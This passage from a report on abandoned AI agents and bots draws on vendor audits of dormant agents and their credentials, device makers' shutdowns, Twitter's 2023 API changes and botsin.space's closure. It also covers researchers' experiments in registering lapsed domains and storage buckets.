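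Some of these agents may have been working as intended. An agent that prepares a quarterly report runs about every 91 days, so it passes the 60-day mark and looks dormant for about a month before each run. If such agents ran on different dates, about a third of them would look dormant on any given day. But an agent that runs every quarter never goes 180 days without running, so quarterly schedules can't explain the 44%, and that lower figure is the better measure of agents that people have stopped using.

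The audit also recorded what the agents could still do:

- 22.9% of all the agents had at least one unsecured trigger, meaning that they could start in response to a request whose origin they couldn't verify.
- About a quarter of the dormant agents could be started from outside the company through an unsigned webhook, a web address that sets off a program when it receives a message.
- 19% used keys or tokens that never expired and were written directly into the agent's settings.

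Dormant agents were therefore about as exposed to outside requests as agents in general. The weakness seems to come from how people set agents up, and it then remains because nobody maintains them.

An unattended agent could last longer if its credentials never expire, because expiry is one of the ordinary ways such an agent stops. The true share of agents with permanent credentials could be higher than 19%, since this definition does not count permanent keys kept in a separate password store.

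Arrakis has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a platform that finds a company's agents, monitors them and can revoke their permissions, according to CTech's *Former Palantir and Torq veterans raise $8 million Seed*. Published accounts of the audit don't give the exact number of agents, the number of companies or how Arrakis selected them. One customer with thousands of discarded experiments could account for much of the total. The audit could also understate the problem, because companies that pay for agent monitoring may be more careful than most.

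Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, told Pogorelec's publication that nobody removes unused agents because in most companies nobody owns them. This is plausible, but the published figures don't show whether it is true. They cover only when agents last ran and what they could access, and an agent that has gone unused for six months may still have an owner at the company.

### Chatbots that nobody has used

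*The Agentic Pulse*, from another security vendor, Token Security, reports a similar pattern for a simpler kind of agent, which the company calls agentic chatbots. Employees build these assistants on services such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot and connect them to company data. The report found that 65.4% of them had never been used, although their access remained active. Of the connections these chatbots use to act on outside systems, 51% relied on a fixed credential in the chatbot's settings.

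These chatbots run only when a user types a request, so one that nobody has used has never run. The 65.4% therefore contains no abandoned agents in the strict sense. It is also a poor measure of how long people leave unused chatbots in place, because it would include a chatbot made the day before the count. Token Security doesn't give the number of chatbots or the dates of its count.

The figure also applies to a minority of agents, since 68.6% of the agents at the company's customers, such as coding assistants, ran on employees' own computers. If both percentages describe the same customers, never-used chatbots make up at most about a fifth of all the agents.

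In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026), Token Security's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, compares unused chatbots to forgotten service accounts, the logins that companies create for programs. Security teams have learned to look for those accounts, but Apelblat thinks chatbots are harder to track because business staff create them, often outside the usual access reviews. A colleague may see a helpful assistant without realising that it can access the customer database.

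### How each survey would classify an abandoned agent

The server studies and the agent audits are both limited because they classify servers and agents by recent activity, while abandonment depends on whether anyone is still attending to them. The table applies both methods to several agents.

| Agent | Koomey and Taylor's method | Arrakis's method |
|---|---|---|
| Attended, wakes every 30 minutes | Server active | In use |
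| Abandoned, wakes every 30 minutes | Server active | In use |
| Abandoned, one short run a day | Server idle | In use |
| Attended, one run a quarter | Server idle | Dormant for about a month each quarter |
| Stopped a year ago, on a machine that is still on and does nothing else | Server comatose | Dormant, if still enabled |

The first two rows are identical, so this kind of survey can't show whether a working agent is abandoned or attended. A low dormant share also wouldn't show that a company has few forgotten agents, because if they all kept running their daily jobs, the audit would find no dormant agents at all.

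About 24% of the enabled agents in Arrakis's sample had run in the previous 60 days, so the share that were both abandoned and running regularly could be anywhere from zero to about 24%. The 24% limit doesn't apply to hobbyists' agents, which are more likely to run on a timer than a company's experimental chatbots are.

### Agents left by departing employees

A better approach is to start with operators who are known to have gone and check what their agents are doing. Operators who have left a job are suitable because the employer records the date they left. Researchers then don't have to infer from an agent's activity whether anyone is looking after it.

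What happens to an agent after its creator leaves depends largely on whose credentials it uses. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, reports findings by Nudge Security, another vendor, that agents built inside customer databases and project trackers often run on an employee's own login. Such an agent should fail when the employer closes that login, as long as the employer also cancels any tokens issued under it. An agent with its own key is not affected. Token Security sorts company agents into three types, and their usual credentials suggest different outcomes:

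| Type of agent | Usual credentials | What starts it | Likely result when its creator leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local agent on an employee's computer | The employee's own | Usually the employee | Stops when the employer closes the account or takes back the computer |
| Agentic chatbot | Often a fixed key or a shared login | Anyone with access who types a request | Sits unused, or goes on answering colleagues |
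| Production agent on the company's cloud | Its own | Timers, incoming messages and other events | Keeps running |

Production agents are therefore the most likely to become abandoned in the strict sense, and neither vendor has published separate usage figures for them. But an engineering team usually builds them, so a colleague may take over when one person leaves. A small scheduled agent that one employee set up alone and never mentioned is probably the greater danger.

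An employer can't hand over or switch off an agent it doesn't know about. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. In the previous year, 82% had discovered agents they hadn't known about, and 41% had done so more than once. Respondents most often found them among internal scripts and automated jobs, where an agent on a timer would typically be.

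An agent unknown to the security team isn't necessarily abandoned, since its creator may use it every day. The answers also don't show how many agents each organisation found. Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the survey has the same commercial interest behind it as the chatbot figures.

Answers about visibility also vary a lot between surveys. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 68% of respondents reported high confidence that they could see their agents. Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps* describes Rubrik's survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders. Only 23% claimed full visibility, and Rubrik, which sells data security software, thought even that was probably too high. "High confidence" and "full visibility" are different standards, but the gap is a reason not to rely on managers' beliefs about their own systems.

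Companies seem to take more care when starting agents than when retiring them. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 59% of organisations reported clear records of what each agent was for, but only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, and only 19% were highly confident that they fully retire them.

Estimates for credentials in general differ more. NHI Mgmt Group says 20% of organisations have a formal process for withdrawing software keys, while Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security When Authorization Outlives Intent* reports that 51% have no formal process for revoking long-lived keys, so up to 49% could have one. Companies may fail to follow a formal process, or may delete a leaver's agent without having one. None of these surveys counts agents whose creators have left, although security tools that search for agents whose owners' accounts have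 been disabled could supply that count.

Many of these agents could do only part of their work without a human. In the January survey, 13% of respondents described their agents as fully autonomous. Another 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks alone but required a person to review riskier ones, and 24% kept a person involved in most tasks. If the reviewer was the employee who left, the agent may wait indefinitely for approval of a large purchase but still look active because it continues to sort tickets and send routine replies.

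NHI Mgmt Group, drawing on a proposal by the login company 1Kosmos, recommends tying each agent's access to its owner's employment. The agent would receive only short-lived credentials, and the login system would check that its owner was still employed before issuing new ones. The agent would then stop soon after its owner left, even if nobody remembered it existed.

The employer would need an accurate record of who owns each agent and have to name a new owner for any agent it wanted to keep. The check would miss agents with permanent keys until someone replaced those keys. The method also requires an employer that knows who has left, so it would not work for a hobbyist's agent.

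## Connected devices after their makers closed

An agent can also lose a company it depends on. Few companies that host AI agents have closed, but makers of smart-home hubs, toys and wearable gadgets have been failing for years. Their products, called connected devices, rely on software and often on servers that the maker pays for. When the maker closes, all its devices can lose those servers at once.

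When a device's maker closes, the owner is usually still there, whereas an abandoned agent has no operator but still has its suppliers. The closures are therefore direct evidence about losing an outside service, but only indirect evidence about machines that nobody looks after. They are also a biased sample, because closures that break nothing rarely make the news.

### The AI Pin stopped with its server

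The Humane AI Pin, a $699 wearable that answered questions through an AI service on Humane's servers, first shipped in April 2024. According to Tom's Guide's *The Humane AI Pin is officially dead*, Humane had sold only about 10,000 pins and accessories by that August.

HP agreed in February 2025 to buy most of Humane, the maker of the AI Pin, for $116 million. TechSpot reports that HP took the software, more than 300 patents and patent applications, and some of the staff, but not the pin business. The pins were to lose calls, texts and AI answers at noon Pacific time on 28 February. Fortune (2025) covered the closure on 19 February, so owners had little more than a week's notice. After the shutdown, the pins could do little more than show their battery level, according to 404 Media's *The Humane AI Pin* (2025).

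Humane's devices became useless because HP didn't need the service they relied on and left it out of the purchase, though it could have afforded to keep it running. *A Giga-Sunset For Gigaset IoT Devices* (Voronova, 2024) describes how Gigaset's smart-home devices also became useless when the company shut down its servers in 2024.

### Moxie's owners had to run their own server

Moxie was a small robot that used a language model to talk with children. Its maker, Embodied, announced in December 2024 that it was closing because its lead investor had withdrawn at the last minute. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* told customers that Moxie would probably stop within days and that the terms of service allowed this without notice. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* explains that no company would be left to pay for the robot's AI.

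The same notice said that nothing could replace the cloud services locally. Within weeks, Embodied released a partial replacement, OpenMoxie, a program that owners could run at home. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* and DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a copy of the project's instructions, describe what an owner had to do:

1. Switch the robot on and let it download a final update, which could take an hour. Embodied planned to shut its servers by 30 January 2025, so this had to happen first.
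2. Install OpenMoxie on a computer on the same home network.
3. Open an account with OpenAI and buy credits, which pay for speech recognition and conversation.

Owners who did all this got back the daily missions and reading exercises, but not some newer activities, such as Story Maker. A robot that was in storage throughout January missed the update. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* says many users missed it, and *Tips for purchasing a Moxie robot from the M3GAN 2.0 movie* tells second-hand buyers that OpenMoxie needs the correct software version.

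The remaining robots could be saved because Embodied was willing to release the replacement and its servers stayed on long enough to deliver the update. But OpenMoxie still depends on a hosted model, which the owner now pays for instead of Embodied. A rescued Moxie therefore has much the same weak points as the history society's agent, including expiring credits and model retirement.

### Insteon's hubs went dark and came back

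Insteon made hubs that controlled lights and other household equipment. On 14 April 2022 its servers stopped without warning. Four days later, the company had still made no announcement and its status page listed every service as online, according to SiliconANGLE's *Home automation company Insteon reportedly goes out of business* (2022). *Insteon shuts down leaving smart home users stranded* (Rogerson, 2022) reports that the company later emailed customers to say it was dissolving the business after a sale expected in March had failed.

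In *Insteon (the company) is dead... can the hub be redirected?*, Jacques (2022) found on the first day that a separate home-automation program could still control the devices over the local network. However, according to TinkerTry, many owners could no longer reach their hubs to change when lights went on and off. There would also be no more updates to fix security flaws. A hub that kept following its old timetable would have resembled an abandoned agent, since it would have been carrying out instructions that its owner couldn't edit.

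Insteon's hubs suddenly came back online in June. A group of users had taken over the business, according to *Insteon is back following takeover by users* (Rogerson, 2022). Stacey on IoT had doubted that a buyer would pay for Amazon servers and continued updates, but these buyers had Insteon equipment in their own homes.

The hubs reconnected when the servers came back, so a hub whose owner had died in May could presumably have reconnected too, as long as it still had power and broadband. A dormant agent whose gateway keeps trying to reach a closed service could likewise resume after a long gap if someone restored the service, but only if the agent's credentials still worked and its scheduled job hadn't been disabled.

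### Futurehome's buyer introduced a fee

Futurehome, a Norwegian company that sold its smart-home hub for a single payment, went bankrupt in May 2025. It said its system was in 38,000 households. Rojas (2026) reports in *A smart home hub sold once for a flat fee* that a new company, half owned by Futurehome's former owners, bought the platform from the bankruptcy estate on 20 May and kept the servers running.

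On 26 June the new company began requiring a subscription of about $117 a year after a four-week trial. Households that didn't pay lost the app's controls and their automatic schedules, although manual switches still worked. An electric car charger also stopped waiting for cheaper overnight power. The chief executive said the company needed the money for stable operation, development and support.

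The buyer kept the servers running because it thought customers would pay for them. This kind of rescue excludes anyone who doesn't notice it, because a card stored with the old company doesn't help if the new one requires a fresh agreement. A household whose owner had died would therefore have lost its automation even though the servers never closed.

| Device | Warning before the change | Result | An unattended device |
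|---|---|---|---|
| AI Pin | Little more than a week | Stopped almost completely | Stops |
| Moxie | "Within days", then until 30 January | Owners could run a replacement server | Stops |
| Insteon hub | None | Local control only, then full service after about eight weeks | Could reconnect by itself |
| Futurehome hub | Four-week trial | Full service for subscribers | Keeps only manual control |

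### Few makers state how long support will last

Buyers can rarely learn in advance how long a device will last. In autumn 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, looked for this information on 184 products. They spent up to three minutes on each product's web page and another three on a Google search, according to the FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024).

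The product pages for 163 devices (88.6%) gave no support period or end date. A Google search found one for 43 of these devices but not for the other 120, which made up 65% of the sample. Some of the information found was vague or contradictory. One maker promised "lifetime" support for a device whose security updates had ended in 2021, according to another part of its website.

The staff chose products mainly from magazines' lists of recommended devices, so the sample isn't random and probably favours well-known brands. Obscure brands may well disclose less. The study also measured only what a shopper could find quickly, so it left out some of what makers had published in manuals or contracts.

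A company may also end a service before the date it promised. The parent company of Neato, a defunct maker of robot vacuum cleaners, had promised to keep the app working until 2028. 9to5Mac's *Neato cloud shutdown is the latest example of a failed company* reports that the parent company decided to end the service about three years early.

FTC staff argue that failing to disclose a support period could break US law on warranties and deceptive practices. But Consumer Reports' *Should Humane's Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* finds the law unclear on how long makers must support a device. It also asks whether a company that buys only a maker's assets, as HP did with Humane, takes on any duty to the maker's customers.

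### What happens to running servers in an insolvency

Whoever manages a failed company's property has to raise money for its creditors. Servers cost money every day, so they usually stay on only if someone might buy the service as a working business or a parent company agrees to pay for them.

Insteon's owner, SmartLabs, used an assignment for the benefit of creditors, in which a company hands its assets to a new legal entity that sells them and pays the creditors what it can. Stacey on IoT reports that this entity wrote to creditors on 12 April 2022, asking for their claims by September. The servers went offline two days later. The planned sale had already fallen through, so there was little reason to keep paying for them.

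On 12 October 2026, Character.ai, a service on which people chat with AI characters, entered Chapter 11, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it sells its assets or reorganises its debts. The company's notice to users, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), said that every service was still available and billing was unchanged, but that the platform would close if no suitable buyer appeared.

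On 2 December Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition was the winning bidder in its bankruptcy auction. The bid, worth over $32 million, covers the brand, website, apps and AI models. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says the platform will continue to operate. The sale still faced a court hearing later that month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). By then the service had run for seven weeks in bankruptcy and had kept charging customers' cards for subscriptions, including any they had forgotten.

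Customer data is often among a failed company's most valuable assets. Embodied planned to delete its users' data when it dissolved, unless it found a buyer to take the data over. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) describes Character.ai's argument that its privacy policy already allowed such a transfer. Forty-two attorneys general objected. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports their claim that the data includes chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

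Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) quotes North Carolina's attorney general as saying that the court has since ordered a consumer privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data. The ombudsman is an independent expert who advises the court but doesn't decide the matter. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew how the company had built its models, but accepted that a court would want to sell such assets before they lose value.

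The same questions would arise if a company that hosts agents went bankrupt, and the data could be more dangerous. Its servers might hold customers' logins as well as their conversations, so a buyer could gain access to thousands of email accounts. Customers who had forgotten their agents would be the least likely to object or change their passwords.

A web domain can be sold with the rest of the business, as was planned for Character.ai's website. If nobody buys or renews it, the registration lapses and a stranger can take it over.

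A company's servers may stop as soon as it closes or keep running for years. Insteon's stopped before customers heard that the business was dissolving. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported Embodied's closure on 10 December, and its servers lasted up to seven weeks after the closure became public. Neato's continued longer because a parent company was paying for them. These cases are too few for an average, but none of the services lasted long without someone deciding to fund it.

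### Agents on a maker's servers and on a customer's own account

Relay, a service businesses used to build agents and automate routine work across their other software, is the closest case to an AI agent. Ghanaian Times' *AI automation startup Relay shuts down, staff joins Google’s Chrome team* reports that it announced its closure in July 2026. Free customers lost access on 15 August, and The Stack's *Relay shuts up shop as CEO heads to AI-ify Chrome* (2026) says the app would stop completely on 14 September. Google hired the founder and several colleagues.

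An agent that ran only on Relay's servers would have stopped when they shut down, whether or not anyone was supervising it. Attentive customers had at least six weeks to rebuild their agents elsewhere, but nobody was there to rebuild an abandoned one. An orderly closure like this should therefore eliminate a larger share of abandoned agents than of supervised ones.

The history society's agent is less exposed to a company closing because the retired teacher rented the machine and opened the model account directly. If OpenClaw's developers stopped work, the teacher's copy of the gateway would keep running but, like an Insteon hub in the spring of 2022, would get no more security fixes. The agent would still depend on the host and the model provider, but a customer with their own account depends on one fewer company.

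Many agents fall between these two arrangements. A business might keep an agent's instructions on a start-up's platform but pay OpenAI directly for the model. If the start-up closes, the agent stops, but any copy of the OpenAI key still works, and the business may not remember creating the key.

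## Twitter bots after the 2023 API changes

A company can also cut off programs that depend on it while staying in business. In 2023 Twitter, now called X, ended most free automated access to its platform. Most of the affected accounts were bots, simple programs that post automatically, and few used a language model. Their makers had to act within a few months or the bots would lose access. This was close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for a whole group at about the same time.

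Most hobby bots reached Twitter through its API (application programming interface), which Allem (2023) describes as a software "middleman" between two applications. The bot sent Twitter the text of a post along with a key, and Twitter checked the key and published the text. Nobody had to open the website or log in, so a bot's maker could easily forget about the bot.

### Student bots still posting after five years

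Alan Levine, who writes CogDogBlog, taught a course in 2017 and 2018 in which students made Twitter bots. Each bot ran from a Google spreadsheet that assembled random sentences and posted them with the student's key. In April 2023 Levine noticed that at least three bots from about 2018 had kept posting until that week, long after the students had moved on.

These bots are probably the clearest cases of programs that ran for years after their makers lost interest. Neither Google nor Twitter charged for this kind of use, and the bots' keys evidently hadn't expired. An AI agent that relies on a paid model is less likely to last this long. Levine doesn't say how many bots the class made, so the three survivors could be most of them or very few.

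Twitter had already put such bots at risk in November 2019, when it planned to deactivate accounts that nobody had logged in to for six months. V Buckenham, who ran a bot-hosting service and posts as v21, warned in *v21's Twitter Archive—№ 62,342* that this included bots that were still posting, and advised makers to set a calendar reminder to log in. Posting through the API didn't count as a login under that plan, whereas X's current help pages suggest that automated access may count, but the student bots survived in either case.

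### From announcement to cut-off

Twitter announced on 1 February 2023 that free API access would end on 9 February. Elon Musk, who had bought the company the previous October, blamed scammers and said that charging about $100 a month and checking identities would "clean things up greatly" (Social Media Today, 2023). After complaints, he promised free access for bots with "good content" (Fortune, 2023). The day before the original deadline, Twitter moved it to 13 February, according to the forum thread *Twitter ending free api access*. It later postponed the cut-off again without giving a new date.

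The new terms came on 29 March. Twitter (2023) gave developers until 29 April at the latest to move to one of the new plans:

| Plan | Price per month | Posts per month | Posts it could read per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 1,500 per app | None |
| Basic | $100 | 3,000 per user, 50,000 per app | 10,000 |
| Enterprise | By application | By agreement | By agreement |

*Tweepy and Twitter* (Mateer, 2023) notes that the free plan allowed 50 posts a day in practice. Twitter later added a $5,000 plan between Basic and Enterprise.

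The first cut-offs began around 4 April, according to Engadget's *Twitter shut off its free API* (2023). On 20 April Twitter suspended another large group of apps. Techrights (2023), whose chat bot was among them, published the notice. The bot's maker could reactivate the app for free, but had to read the notice, sign up for a new plan, choose which app to keep and update the code to a newer version of the API.

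Many popular bots kept running past the April deadline. @PossumEveryHour, which posted a picture of a possum every hour to more than 500,000 followers, lost access on 23 June, according to Creative Collaboration's *Twitter is suspending API access for popular bots* (2023). That was eight weeks after the final deadline and 19 weeks after the first one. An announced cut-off date is therefore a poor guide to when an unattended program will stop.

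### Cheap Bots Done Quick

The largest documented loss was Cheap Bots Done Quick, Buckenham's free service. Users wrote sentence templates and linked them to a Twitter account, and the service did the posting. Twitter cut it off in April. Buckenham, writing as v21, announced its end "after 8 years and 58440 bots" (*v21's Twitter Archive*). Cordite's *Recovering A Long Drive*, an essay on literary bots, puts the number of bots at about 54,000 and says many of their profiles are still on X but no longer post.

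Neither number measures how many bots the change stopped. The first seems to cover every bot ever made with the service, many of which had probably stopped posting years earlier.

All these bots depended on one service's access to Twitter, so makers couldn't keep their bots running there, however diligent they were. The new limits also made it hard to run a shared service. Even the $100 plan allowed only 50,000 posts a month, enough for about 1,670 bots posting once a day, or 3% of the total ever made. Depending on one service had already caused problems in June 2018, when Twitter banned it because some of its bots had allegedly spammed hashtags. The Next Web (2018) reported that the ban also silenced @tinycarebot, which reminded 125,000 followers to look after themselves.

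After the 2023 cut-off, bot makers couldn't log in to retrieve their templates because the login went through Twitter. Buckenham offered to find the templates by hand for anyone who asked.

### Nobody counted the bots before and after

There is no reliable count of how many bots stopped. Mendoza (2023), in *RIP Twitter bots*, predicted that "thousands" would disappear, but that prediction was made the day after the announcement.

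The closest study is *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023). It used Botometer, a program that estimates how much an account behaves like a bot, to score accounts that posted in the two months before and after Musk's purchase. Scores for spam and fake followers rose overall. The study also compared December 2022 with the preceding five weeks, in case new measures against bots had taken time to work, and found no overall fall. But the data end on 31 December, three months before the first API cut-offs, so they can't show the effect of the API change.

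The change also made it much harder to count bots afterward, because researchers had used the API to collect posts and the free plan no longer let them read any. Botometer was the state of the art in bot detection only until 2023, according to *Kai-Cheng Yang* (Zuckerman, 2023), a report of a talk by the tool's creator.

Even a good count would have shown only how many bots had stopped posting on Twitter. Like an agent that has lost its account, a bot that has stopped posting may still be running, and the students' spreadsheets may have kept trying to post for months.

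### What the survivors had in common

Named cases have to stand in for a count.

| Bot or service | What it did | Response | Result on Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| @isamericagrate | Posted random political sentences | Levine signed up again by hand | Resumed |
| @breaking_frames | Posted *Breaking Bad* frame by frame | Its maker decided to pay | Set to continue to the last episode |
| @SbFramesInOrder | Posted *SpongeBob SquarePants* frame by frame | Its maker chose to move it to Bluesky | Stopped |
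| Fuego | Gathered links that journalists shared | Nieman Lab declined to pay more than $42,000 | Stopped |
| New York transit alerts | Posted delays and service changes | The agency publicly left the platform | Resumed with free access |

Every bot in the table that survived had someone who acted to keep it running. Levine's case is the most useful because his bot was built on the same kind of spreadsheet as his students' bots. After Twitter suspended it, he found the right page in the developer site, switched to the free plan, created a new project, generated new keys and pasted them into the spreadsheet. A student who no longer thought about a bot would not have done this. Levine's bot worked again, although he expected it to fail once Twitter switched off the old version of the API.

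Some services and bots lost access or shut down even though their operators were still attending to them. According to Engadget, Echobox, a company that schedules publishers' posts, lost access while trying to buy the most expensive plan. Harvard's Nieman Journalism Lab closed its bot Fuego, as The Desk reported in *Nieman Journalism Lab shuts down Twitter bot 'Fuego'* (2023). The maker of another bot told followers there was "no intention" of paying and directed them to a copy on Mastodon, according to Gizmodo.

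Bots that posted infrequently could keep running on the free plan, but only if their makers signed up again. An hourly bot posts about 730 times a month, less than half the free allowance, yet the @PossumEveryHour account announced that it would close. Vice describes a bot that posted watercolours of fruit every three hours, which would have used a sixth of the allowance. The free plan didn't let bots that replied to people read the messages they were supposed to answer.

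On 2 May, Twitter restored free API access for verified government and publicly owned services, according to Fortune. The National Weather Service had warned that a limit of about 50 automated posts could block severe-weather alerts (CBS, *Will the National Weather Service lose the ability to auto-publish some tweets?*, 2023). New York's transit agency had stopped posting alerts in late April after losing access, and it resumed on 4 May (announcement reproduced in Engadget, *NYC's transport authority returns to Twitter as free API access is restored*, 2023).

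These cases are a biased sample because reporters found them largely through farewells or complaints that the bots' makers posted. An abandoned bot has no one to post either, so the share of bots that stopped simply because no one responded could be much higher than the press coverage suggests.

### Spam bots had reason to adapt

Musk's stated aim was to stop malicious bots, but many of them may never have used the API. Álex Barredo, who made the bot @BigTechAlert, told BuzzFeed News that most spam bots didn't use it, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Twitter Is Killing Off the Fun Bots*. A program can post without the API by controlling a web browser as a person would. Barredo considered rebuilding @BigTechAlert to work without the API. Tsai (2023), in *New Twitter API Tiers*, thought a free plan for posting made little sense as a measure against bots.

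Spam certainly continued. On 17 April 2023, Willison found hundreds of accounts that had accidentally published a chatbot's stock refusal (*Latest Twitter search results for "as an AI language model"*, 2023). This is weak evidence about the API change because Twitter had not finished cutting off access. Later evidence is stronger. X removed 1.7 million bots in October 2025 to reduce reply spam, according to WIRED's *X's Big Bot Purge*. *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (The News International, 2026) reports another round in July 2026. During that campaign, X posted live updates for 24 hours on how the spam changed in response to its countermeasures (Montti, *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*, 2026).

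The number of accounts X removes depends partly on how hard it looks for them, so these figures can't show whether spam rose or fell after 2023, but they do show that charging for the API didn't eliminate spam. Spammers will repair their bots because they earn money from them, while few hobbyists would pay $100 a month to post photos of possums.

The change therefore mostly removed bots that nobody was willing to maintain, whether or not they were harmful. A spam bot whose operator had died would also have stopped if it used the API. The change wouldn't have affected a spam bot that worked through a browser, though a later purge might have removed it. Many current AI agents can use a browser, so a similar change today would probably stop a smaller share of them.

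### When doing nothing kept access

X changed its prices again in 2026, but this time a developer who did nothing could keep access. In February it effectively ended the free plan and moved active free users to paying for each request, with a one-time $10 voucher, according to Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026). In June it also moved customers on the old Basic plan to paying for each request unless they opted out, according to maxrave.dev's *X is moving legacy Basic API plans to pay-per-use* (2026). The Basic plan's price had by then risen to $200 a month, according to Duong's *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (2026).

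The $10 voucher could keep an unattended bot posting for weeks or months. OpenTweet (2026), which sells an alternative way to post, gives X's price as about 1.5 cents for an ordinary post and 20 cents for one containing a link, so $10 buys 666 ordinary posts or 50 with links. The history society's agent, which publishes one post a day, could continue for about 22 months, or for seven weeks if every post linked to a photograph. A bot that posted hourly without links would use up the voucher in four weeks. X also offers auto-reload, which would keep any of these bots posting for longer.

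### The closure of botsin.space

Some makers moved their bots to Mastodon, a network of separately run servers that exchange posts. A popular destination was botsin.space, a server for bots that the programmer Colin Mitchell had opened in April 2017. Mitchell recalls in muffinlabs' *botsin.space postmortem* (2024) that during 2022 the server's monthly active accounts rose from 700 to 1,100 and its monthly posts from just under one million to three million. He links the increase to Musk's purchase of Twitter. The increase came before the API change, so it isn't evidence of how many bots moved because of the new prices.

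Mitchell ran the server for years with little effort, and early on it needed almost no attention for long stretches. But storage and bandwidth costs kept growing, donations never covered them, and a software upgrade slowed the server down. In a closing notice in October 2024, Mitchell announced that botsin.space would stop accepting posts in mid-December. Mastodon (2024), the organisation that develops the software, repeated the news in its monthly bulletin.

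On 16 December Mitchell made the server read-only, so every bot there lost the ability to post on the same day and could continue only if somebody set it up elsewhere. This was a cleaner test than Twitter's API changes, which involved a paid plan, exemptions and months of uneven enforcement.

Other people had offered to fund the server or take it over, which might have saved the unattended bots too. Mitchell refused, partly to protect the privacy of the bots' owners. At least one offer came from someone Mitchell knew to be malicious.

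Even attentive makers didn't save all their bots. Kingsborough LibTech's *Thanksgiving challenge, bots edition* describes five bots on the server and a plan to move three. In *New fediverse instance for my bots*, Bortzmeyer (2025) reports that it was "surprisingly difficult" to move two bots that answered technical questions about the internet. Many servers had closed registration or took a long time to approve newcomers, and some didn't want bots. On others, the functions that a bot needs to read messages didn't work. Bortzmeyer eventually put both bots on the server that already hosted his main account.

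The closure also prompted some new work. *Last Week in Fediverse* describes a bot program by Terence Eden that needs only two files, and reports that Flipboard, a news-reading app, took over some automated news accounts. Nobody seems to have counted how many bots moved and how many disappeared.

### What a current agent could do differently

The old bots couldn't read a suspension notice, register for a new plan, pay a fee or rewrite their own code. Some current agents can do part of this. An agent with a browser and its operator's developer login might well complete the steps Levine took in 2023. Gizmodo notes that applicants for the free plan had to tell Twitter how they planned to use it, and a language model could easily write that explanation.

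Moving to another Mastodon server would be harder, because a human administrator may have to approve the new account and can refuse all bots. The agent would also have to learn of the change in time. Twitter told developers little in April 2023, and Echobox lost access without notice.

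## Experiments in taking over abandoned domains, storage and credentials

Some online services disappear because their owner stops renewing an address, such as a web domain. A stranger can then register that address and receive anything that software still sends to it. Security researchers have done this several times, usually for a few dollars, to see what would arrive. They found that software keeps contacting services that no longer exist. Their results also suggest that someone new might take control of an abandoned agent.

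### Why a lapsed name is dangerous

A program usually finds another computer by name. A developer writes the name into the program or its settings, and the program looks up the name's current address each time it connects. The lookup doesn't reveal that the name has a new owner. In *Echoes of the Past*, Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues (2026) note that people also trust and revisit a domain they know after its owner has let it expire and somebody else has registered it.

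Storage has a similar weakness. Amazon's S3 service keeps files in "buckets" that customers name. In the cases below, anyone with an Amazon account could register a bucket's name after its owner had deleted it.

A company can also lose control of part of a domain it still owns. Suppose the domain's records direct one web address to a rented cloud service. If the company gives up the service but leaves the record in place, whoever next registers the service's name controls what visitors to that address see. The leftover entry is called a dangling record.

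How much a new owner can do depends on how the software uses the reply. A program that only displays a picture is in little danger, but one that installs whatever it receives could give the new owner control of the machine. Digital signatures reduce the danger by letting a program check that a file comes from the expected maker, since a stranger who buys the maker's old domain doesn't get the maker's signing key.

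### Three experiments by watchTowr

The security company watchTowr has published three experiments of this kind. *We Spent $20 To Achieve RCE* (2024) covers an old domain-registry server, *8 Million Requests Later* covers storage buckets, and *Backdooring Your Backdoors* covers tools that attackers had left on hacked websites.

| | Registry server | Storage buckets | Attackers' tools |
|---|---|---|---|
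| What watchTowr registered | One domain | About 150 buckets | More than 40 domains |
| Cost | $20 | A little over $400, including logging | About $20 per domain |
| Length of observation | 30 August to 4 September 2024 | Two months | Not stated |
| What arrived | 2.5 million queries from more than 135,000 systems | More than 8 million requests | Signals from more than 4,000 hacked systems |
| Kinds of sender | Mail servers, security services, certificate issuers, universities | Governments, armed forces, banks, large companies, universities | Websites of governments, courts and universities, among others |

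The registry server had answered questions about who owned web addresses ending in .mobi. The registry moved the service to a new address, and the old domain seems to have expired in December 2023, about eight months before watchTowr bought it. Programs around the world were still contacting the old domain because their developers had written it into the code.

Many of the queries came from mail servers, which look up a sender's domain when they filter spam. The most serious came from companies that issue web certificates. Some of these companies confirm a request by emailing the domain's registered owner, and they were using watchTowr's server to look up that owner. One of them, GlobalSign, accepted a watchTowr email address as a contact for microsoft.mobi. In January 2025, ICANN (2025), which coordinates the domain name system, told registries and domain sellers which other old server domains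 they should buy back.

In the storage experiment, machines and people requested software updates, web page code, images of whole computers, and templates for setting up cloud systems. Some of the machines were new network security appliances that a cloud system had apparently started automatically to meet demand. They requested their configuration from one of the lapsed buckets, and whoever supplied it would have controlled them. Of the three experiments, this one is the closest to the case of an unattended agent, because the appliances seem to have made these requests without human involvement.

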